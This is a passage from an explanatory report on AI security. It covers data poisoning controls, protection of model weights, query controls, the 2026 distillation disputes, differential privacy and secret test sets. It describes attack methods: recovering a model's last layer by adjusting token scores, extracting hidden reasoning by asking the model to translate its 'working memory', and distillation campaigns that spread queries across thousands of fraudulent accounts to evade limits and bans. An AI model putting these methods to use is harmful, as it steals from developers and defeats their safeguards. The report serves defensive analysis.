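| Logging | Signed ledger of changes to data | Audit trail for datasets, models and prompts | Logs of access and changes |
| Labellers | No specific advice | No specific advice | Vet them, or limit how much each one labels |
| Two-person controls | No specific advice | No specific advice | Use where necessary |
| Public data | Verify it before use and discard files that fail a checksum | Record where it came from and how the developer obtained it | Use untrusted data only as a last resort |

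The NCSC pays particular attention to labellers because they directly influence what a model learns. It suggests that developers who cannot vet their labellers divide the dataset so that nobody has access to all of it. For example, if 20 people share 100,000 images equally, a dishonest labeller can mislabel at most 5% of them. Some poisoning attacks need far fewer, so the developer might also give some images to two people and compare their labels.

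Two-person controls require a second person to approve a sensitive action. They work well for changes to a cleaning filter, because a colleague can read the few lines of code that changed. They are less useful for approving a whole pretraining corpus, because the second person can check its source, size and checksum but can read very little of the text in its billions of documents.

The UK code requires developers to keep training data within their training and development environments, but exempts publicly available data. This is reasonable, since an attacker gains nothing by stealing a copy of Wikipedia. The exemption does not extend to the code's instructions to use version control and secure pipelines. When developers follow the NSA's advice to classify data by sensitivity and the protection it needs, they need to consider tampering as well as secrecy. If they consider only secrecy, they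 will give public data the weakest protection against tampering.

Some of the advice is difficult for language model developers to follow. The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better ways to establish trust exist. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records can easily avoid web-crawled data, but a company that pretrains a language model cannot, because few other sources are large enough.

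The UK government also commissioned a guide to its code from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for several kinds of organisation, including a software company that trains an existing model further to detect fraud. Organisations can meet the code in other ways. The guide also lets them decide how often to repeat checks, since "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. It does not explain how an outsider could verify that an organisation complies.

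### Which rules are binding?

None of this guidance is binding in itself. The UK code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to review the joint guidance. NIST states that organisations do not have to use its overlays.

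The UK code has also influenced a European standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK describes the standard as building on the code. Companies generally have to follow such a standard only if a law or contract requires it.

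Several broader rules are binding. US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53, so least privilege can be mandatory for their AI systems even without an overlay. EU and UK data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, including data collected from public websites.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed this requirement. Article 55 already requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. Neither article specifically requires checksums, separate accounts or two-person approval.

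### How good is the evidence?

Experiments support some of the advice about public data. The NSA recommends checking linked images and randomising Wikipedia snapshots, based on 2023 research into attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. Its advice on access controls, encryption and secure storage comes from general security standards. The NCSC says securing infrastructure is "not unique to ML" and presents logging and two-person controls as ordinary good practice. It also warns that most testing of methods for finding poisoned data has been in academia.

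General practice is a reasonable basis for many of these controls. If a training program has no permission to change its data, an attacker who takes over the program cannot use its account to do so, whatever the data contains. But this does not show how much the controls reduce successful attacks, which also depends on how staff use them. Polyzotis and Zaharia found that engineers often silence data alerts if they cannot tell what caused them or how to respond, so a developer's monitoring system can meet the guidance even if nobody acts on its warnings.

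In May 2025, the NSA recommended adding clean data to make training more robust against a small number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning experiments that Souly and colleagues published that October suggest that this offers little protection.

Insiders and outside software have both caused problems. In October 2024, the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. Two months later, attackers compromised the release process for Ultralytics, a popular software package for image-recognition models, and used it to distribute a cryptocurrency miner. Neither company reported poisoned training data, but narrower permissions might have limited the harm in both cases.

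It is hard to know how often attackers get into training pipelines, partly because companies have little incentive to publicise intrusions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. NIST lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas that need more work.

In the UK government's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed its plan for a code and a global standard, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures are weak evidence of how many developers follow the guidance, because respondents chose to take part and supporting a principle is much easier than giving every program its own account or signing every version of a dataset.

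## How do developers restrict access to the model?

Developers keep a model's weights on systems that few people can reach, and customers send queries through an interface instead of downloading the model. These controls make it harder to steal the weights and slow down attacks that need many queries. They seem to have done much less to stop competitors from training on a model's answers, judging by the accusations American companies and agencies made against Chinese developers in 2026. The controls stop working once a developer publishes the weights.

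### Why guard the model if its data is public?

Anyone with enough storage can download Common Crawl, but to build a language model from it they must discard most of the pages, choose the proportions of different kinds of text, run experiments to find out which choices work, pay for the computing and fine-tune the result. The weights contain the outcome of all this work, so someone who steals them benefits from it without repeating or even understanding it.

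Weights are also easier to secure than knowledge. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report by the American research institute RAND, technical know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. An engineer can't memorise a trillion weights but can remember a rule for filtering web pages and describe it to a new employer.

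Besides competing with the developer, someone who steals the weights can use them to calculate adversarial examples directly and to look for memorised text without waiting for the model to write it. Adversarial examples calculated this way reduced the PubDef defence's accuracy to zero.

### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected laboratories to confine them to data centres.

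Encryption protects stored copies, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some chips therefore include a trusted execution environment, a module isolated from the rest of the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a module can hide a program and its data and issue a certificate showing which program ran, though the protection comes with "important provisos". OWASP recommends using these features where possible to hide the weights even from the engineers who work on the model.

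Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Such limits are practical for language models because their answers are text, which takes up little space.

Technical barriers do not help much if the thief has permission to copy the files. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate inside the company among the possible attacks, along with compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. If two people have to approve any copying of the weights, a bribed employee needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

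### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The team identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Rough budget for one attack |
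|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals working alone | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Laboratories rarely say which level they meet. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk could offer only a personal estimate, because this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic came fairly close to stating its level in May 2025, when it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. It aimed to withstand criminal groups and corporate spies, but not its most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. That is near RAND's level 3, although that level includes insiders. The announcement is a year and a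 half old and describes Anthropic's aims rather than the result of an outside test.

No company appears to have reached Level 5 yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by the most capable states. A company would find it hard to reach this level while hundreds of researchers use the same systems for daily experiments, and the standard is meant to limit how much the security measures slow their work.

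### Controls on queries

A customer who uses a model through an interface never receives the weights. The customer sends text or an image to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can therefore check who is asking, count the queries, decide how much detail to return and look for suspicious patterns. OWASP's *Input threats* describes these controls and their weaknesses.

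| Control | What it hinders | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface instead of a download | Theft of the weights, and attacks that need them | Use a surrogate model |
| Account checks | Anonymous attacks, and attackers returning after a ban | Steal accounts, or open many under false names |
| Rate limits | Evasion by trial and error, and model extraction | Wait, or spread queries over many accounts |
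| Less detailed answers | Membership inference, and evasion guided by confidence scores | Send more queries |
| Monitoring | Long campaigns with repetitive queries | Mix them with ordinary traffic |

Account checks extend the principle of least privilege to customers. They also support the other controls, since a developer cannot limit or ban a user it cannot identify.

In OWASP's example of a rate limit, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. The delay may make the attack too expensive or give the developer time to detect it. But an attacker with 100 accounts would need only 100 minutes. The developer can also cap total queries across all accounts, but a cap low enough to stop the attacker might lock out customers too.

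Rate limits help more against some attacks than others. OWASP estimates that fooling an unfamiliar model takes thousands of queries, while designing a small patch to place on an object takes tens. Testing whether one known person's record was in the training data may take a single query, and a transfer attack needs none. Rate limits are also unsuitable for some services, such as emergency dispatch, where a delayed answer could be dangerous.

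### What detailed answers gave away

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary customer access to copy one layer of commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes the attack.

A language model's last layer converts a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a list of scores, *z*, with one score for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W* *h*

The matrix *W* is part of the model's weights. In OpenAI's small model ada, *d* was 1,024 and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so every list of 50,000 scores was a combination of the same 1,024 columns of *W*. If an attacker collected 2,000 of these lists from different prompts, at most 1,024 would be independent, and the rest would be combinations of those. The attacker could find *d* by counting the independent lists, and could also use the lists to recover *W*, apart from an unknown *d* × *d*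 transformation.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the score of any token, which developers used to encourage or block particular words. The researchers used this feature to push one group of tokens after another into the top five, then worked out the original scores from the probabilities.

Researchers copied the last layers of ada and a second small model, babbage, for less than $20. They also found the internal size, *d*, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that copying its last layer would cost less than $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run it, but the attack revealed the models' internal sizes, which OpenAI had kept secret.

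OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The researchers had suggested, among other things, preventing customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query. They also showed that the attack can work without any probabilities, by changing the adjustment until the model picks a different token, so giving less detail made the attack slower and more expensive but not impossible.

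Anthropic also normally shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, because the full text would be useful for training a competing model. But attackers found ways to obtain the full text. One asked the model to translate its "working memory" into Japanese, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026).

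### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this by using resellers. It said it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies.

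In a June letter, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for another 28.8 million exchanges, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

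Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to journalists' requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had already denied a similar claim in July. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected speculation that its Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy and said that K3's improvement came from its original architecture. The article also says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release,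 accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Moonshot employee joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out only two weeks before K3. Two weeks is too short to pretrain a leading model, but it might be long enough to fine-tune one that was nearly finished. Some researchers said there was no evidence for Kratsios's claim, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

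Chinese officials called the accusations baseless and defended distillation. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

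OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms, although it is not illegal in itself. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, examines more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which openly describe training on American models' answers. These documents are good evidence, independent of Anthropic and the US government, that the practice is widespread. It is less clear how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

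### Why query limits did not prevent it

If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account sent too few queries to stand out by volume alone. The averages below are its totals divided by the number of accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
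| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 5,380 | About 4,300, or 46 a day |

A programmer could easily send 26 queries on an ordinary working day. A limit low enough to block the average account in the Alibaba campaign would therefore also block many honest customers. Some accounts must have sent far more than the average, and a limit might have caught those.

Moonshot's total may include queries from real customers. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed its own users' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Such traffic would look much like normal use because real customers would have written the requests.

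Banning accounts did not stop distillation either, because new accounts replaced the banned ones, according to Anthropic. It wrote that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Monitoring worked better when it compared accounts with each other. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar queries at coordinated times. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic published its findings, MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges.

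A developer may need far fewer than that. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. At one query per minute, a single account can collect 5,000 answers in three and a half days. The team can then reuse them without querying o1 again.

### Different access for different customers

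A developer can reserve some of a model's abilities for customers it has checked. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

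This arrangement lets a security company test its own software with abilities that Anthropic does not want to offer to everyone. It does less to prevent copying, because any Fable customer can collect answers from the same underlying model. It also depends on protecting the weights, because anyone who stole them would probably get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

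### The cost to honest users

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. SecureWorld explains that this could mean shallower reasoning, a different correct method or a change in style. Companies would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not suspected distillers, who could switch accounts if they knew.

The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. Even an accurate detector could make many such mistakes. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. Businesses that send many similar queries, such as a company classifying thousands of customer complaints,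 would be especially likely to be flagged.

Stricter account checks involve less secrecy, but they also affect honest users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people had often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Genuine students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves to get the same access.

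### After the weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over queries. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy without an account, send unlimited queries and read every probability the model outputs. They can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

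The US advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had released that model for anyone to download, so no account check or rate limit could have prevented Moonshot from using it.

A company that fine-tunes a published model can still restrict access to its own version. This protects the changed weights and makes it harder to extract private text from the fine-tuning data, but it does not stop transfer attacks prepared on the parent model.

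## Which dataset information is still worth keeping secret?

Secrecy still protects customers' records, training examples that companies pay experts to write, unpublished test questions and a small amount of dangerous scientific data. Few people hold copies of such data, and outsiders cannot download a substitute. But restricting access to the files is not enough if a model trained on them reveals their contents, or if a supplier keeps its own copy on a poorly protected server.

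### Personal and customer records

Patients' letters are still worth keeping secret because a stranger who reads one has already done harm, whereas an attacker who learns that a developer used Wikipedia has not yet done any. The hospital cannot undo the harm by retraining a model or changing a password.

Removing names from records protects people's privacy less than it seems to. In a 2023 draft guide to privacy, NIST describes how Latanya Sweeney identified people, including the governor of Massachusetts, in a medical database that contained no names. Sweeney did this in 1997 by matching gender, date of birth and postcode against the public voter register. These three details are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

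Companies may also let more people read the raw records than their customers expect. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that leaked OpenAI documents show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. It can therefore limit membership inference and data extraction even if the attacker has the model's weights.

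Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, give the standard definition. Let *f* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

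Pr[*f*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*f*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The number *δ* is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

Suppose a doctor wants to know how many of 1,000 patients have used an illegal drug. Each patient secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has used the drug says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who has not says "yes" 25% of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of patient as from the other, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1, and *δ* is zero.

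A single "yes" is weak evidence that a patient has used the drug, but the doctor can still estimate how many patients have. If nobody had used it, about 250 patients would say "yes" by chance, and each user adds half a "yes" on average. If 400 patients say "yes", about 300 have used it.

The next table shows how much an attacker could learn in the worst case, ignoring *δ*. The attacker starts with a guess about whether a record was in the data and then studies the result.

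| *ε* | Largest change in probability | Certainty after starting at 50% | Certainty after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At an *ε* of 8, the mathematical guarantee is almost worthless, but real attacks are usually much less successful than the worst case. Wutschitz and colleagues write that in theory only values up to 1 offer meaningful protection, but values up to 10 have reduced the success of actual attacks.

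### A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The algorithm calculates how each training example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then combines the changes from about 518,000 examples and adds random noise. The noise mostly hides details from any single example but preserves patterns that many examples share.

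VaultGemma has an *ε* of at most 2. When given the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50, even when small differences were allowed. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some of its training text.

The model performs much worse than a recent model of the same size, as its scores on three tests show.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
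| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably does not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

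Google's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Since *ε* grows in proportion to the number of copies, it could reach 14 for someone whose details were in such a document, and an *ε* of 14 in theory guarantees almost nothing.

The noise also makes models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on AI topics it had not seen in pretraining. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. The share fell to 33.8% with an *ε* of 16 and to 31.6% with an *ε* of 8, which was no better than before fine-tuning. Another language model checked the claims,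 but human reviewers also found more errors with differential privacy.

The private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. A hospital could therefore teach such a model about common treatments, but not about a rare reaction that only two letters mention. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models tended to invent something in place of what they had not learned, so the hospital's model might make up a different reaction instead of leaving the rare one out.

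Differential privacy does not protect the original files. In a draft since replaced by *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST warned that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" the guarantee. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to protect both the raw data and what is derived from it. The system trains models on records from several hospitals or banks, using trusted execution environments, the isolated hardware that some developers use to protect weights, and adds differential privacy to what leaves that hardware. It relies on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken such hardware before.

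### Keeping records out of the weights

A company can avoid much of this problem by not training on its records. Instead, it can store them in an ordinary database and use a model trained on other data. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents that the employee is allowed to open and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

If a manager and a new recruit both ask whether the company plans to close any offices, the search program may find a confidential memo for the manager but only the public website for the recruit. The model cannot reveal the memo to the recruit because the program did not retrieve it for the recruit's question. If several people are writing a document together, the program can limit its search to files that all of them may open.

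Wutschitz and colleagues call this property non-interference, meaning that changing a file a user may not open has no effect on the answers that user gets. This is as strict as differential privacy with both *ε* and *δ* at zero, yet the model can still use rare facts from the files a user may open. Among the approaches they compared that met this standard, retrieval performed best in tests on two collections of scientific articles. Retrieval also lets the company quickly remove someone's access to a file, because nothing needs retraining.

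Keeping private documents out of the weights also makes dataset information less sensitive. A clinic that does this with patients' letters can say so publicly, because an attacker who studies the weights will find no letters to extract. But if the model can look the letters up, only access permissions protect them. If a new employee is given access by mistake, the model will help them find the letters.

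Retrieval cannot replace all training on private data. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) points out that long retrieved passages increase the computation each query needs, and that fine-tuning is better at teaching a model a writing style or a specialised vocabulary. The paper proposes training a small separate module on each group of files and switching on only the modules that a user's permissions allow. On simulated private data, this improved the model's predictions by 38% for text and 44% to 62% for code, compared with a model trained only on public data. Training a module for every customer of a large company would take too many resources, so the paper suggests that differential privacy may suit that case better.

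### Training examples that companies pay for

AI laboratories pay engineers, lawyers and doctors to write examples and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, one of the suppliers that recruit these experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. A rival that obtained the examples would save much of that expense.

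The instructions for writing training examples may be worth more than the examples themselves. One lawyer's analysis of a contract teaches a model about that contract, but a rival with the guide that tells lawyers what a good analysis contains could commission thousands of analyses. Nobody can reconstruct this kind of dataset information by crawling the web.

Secrecy does less for examples that a model generated, because outsiders can often generate their own, as the OpenThoughts team did to replace DeepSeek's.

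Laboratories depend on their suppliers to keep these secrets, and some have failed. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large supplier, had managed clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider's reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Some of the files were also editable, so an outsider might have changed the instructions that contractors followed.

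Mercor had a more serious breach in March 2026, after attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the harmful versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

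Court filings and the hackers' own claims put the stolen data at about four terabytes:

- roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents
- 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users.

These three items account for the total, and none is a client's training set. But instruction manuals take up very little space, and the samples the hackers published appeared to include internal messages. According to Nolan, reports that clients' datasets and projects were exposed are unconfirmed. The clearest victims were the more than 40,000 people whose names and Social Security numbers may have been taken.

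Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month, when Mercor was discussing double its last valuation. These companies either found that they had lost little or needed the data too much to leave.

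A supplier that works for several rivals is an attractive target because one break-in may expose all of them. Mercor now also wants Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Companies that host AI models and tools carry a similar risk. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that hackers broke into one such company, Fireworks, in October 2026 and reached datasets and billing records. They got in through a cloud provider that Fireworks used, so even a customer that had checked Fireworks carefully might have missed the weak point.

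### Test questions

A test set is still worth keeping secret because cheating on a test requires the actual questions or close copies of them. Knowing that a test covers secondary-school chemistry, for example, does not reveal its answers. This reason does not apply to training sets, since someone who wants to train a good model can use similar data.

Leaked questions inflate scores because a model can memorise the answers. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60% of them without having seen them before. If 100 of the questions were in its training data and it memorised their answers, it will get those 100 right plus about 240 of the other 400. It will score 68% instead of 60%, and nobody can detect the inflation from the score alone.

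Researchers at Scale AI measured this effect in 2024. GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, had been public since 2021, so the researchers wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the most capable models showed little difference. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to drop further, which suggests memorisation was part of the cause.

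The owner of a test can safely publish its subjects, length, scoring rules and a few sample questions. Only the remaining questions have to stay secret. Even those are hard to protect for long, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The developer does not receive the answers, but could pay someone to work them out. The owner can replace questions regularly, but this makes scores from different years harder to compare. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, so the owner needs reviewers it can trust.

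### Dangerous biological data

Some biological data could help people build models that make harmful pathogens easier to design. In February 2026, researchers in *Science* proposed "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Controls on the small share that poses the greatest risk would become stricter with each level, and only approved researchers working on secure systems could use the most sensitive data.

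Such controls can work only if someone applies them before publication. Restricting a dataset that is already public mostly inconveniences honest researchers, so the proposal is much more useful for new experiments than for existing archives.

Restricting new data could also delay scientists who need the same measurements to develop vaccines, which could matter during an outbreak. The classification is itself sensitive, because a public list of the most restricted datasets would show thieves where to look. Another laboratory could repeat the experiments, so secrecy may only delay access to the data, although the delay could last years if the work is slow and expensive.

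### What makes secrecy workable

These four kinds of data differ from public corpora in how many people need a copy and in what an outsider could use instead.

| Data | Who needs a copy | What an outsider could use instead | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | The organisation and its service providers | Nothing, if they want facts about a particular person | The harm is permanent |
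| Commissioned examples | The developer and its supplier | New examples, at a similar cost | The developer loses part of its lead |
| Test questions | The test's owner, and the developer during testing | Nothing, if they want to cheat | The owner can write new questions |
| Dangerous biological data | The laboratory and approved researchers | Repeated experiments | Nobody can withdraw the data |

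How long the information must stay secret varies widely across the rows. A test question may need to stay hidden for a year, and a patient's diagnosis for a lifetime. Of the four, test questions are the closest to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because their owner can replace them after a leak, much as a developer can change unpredictable collection times.
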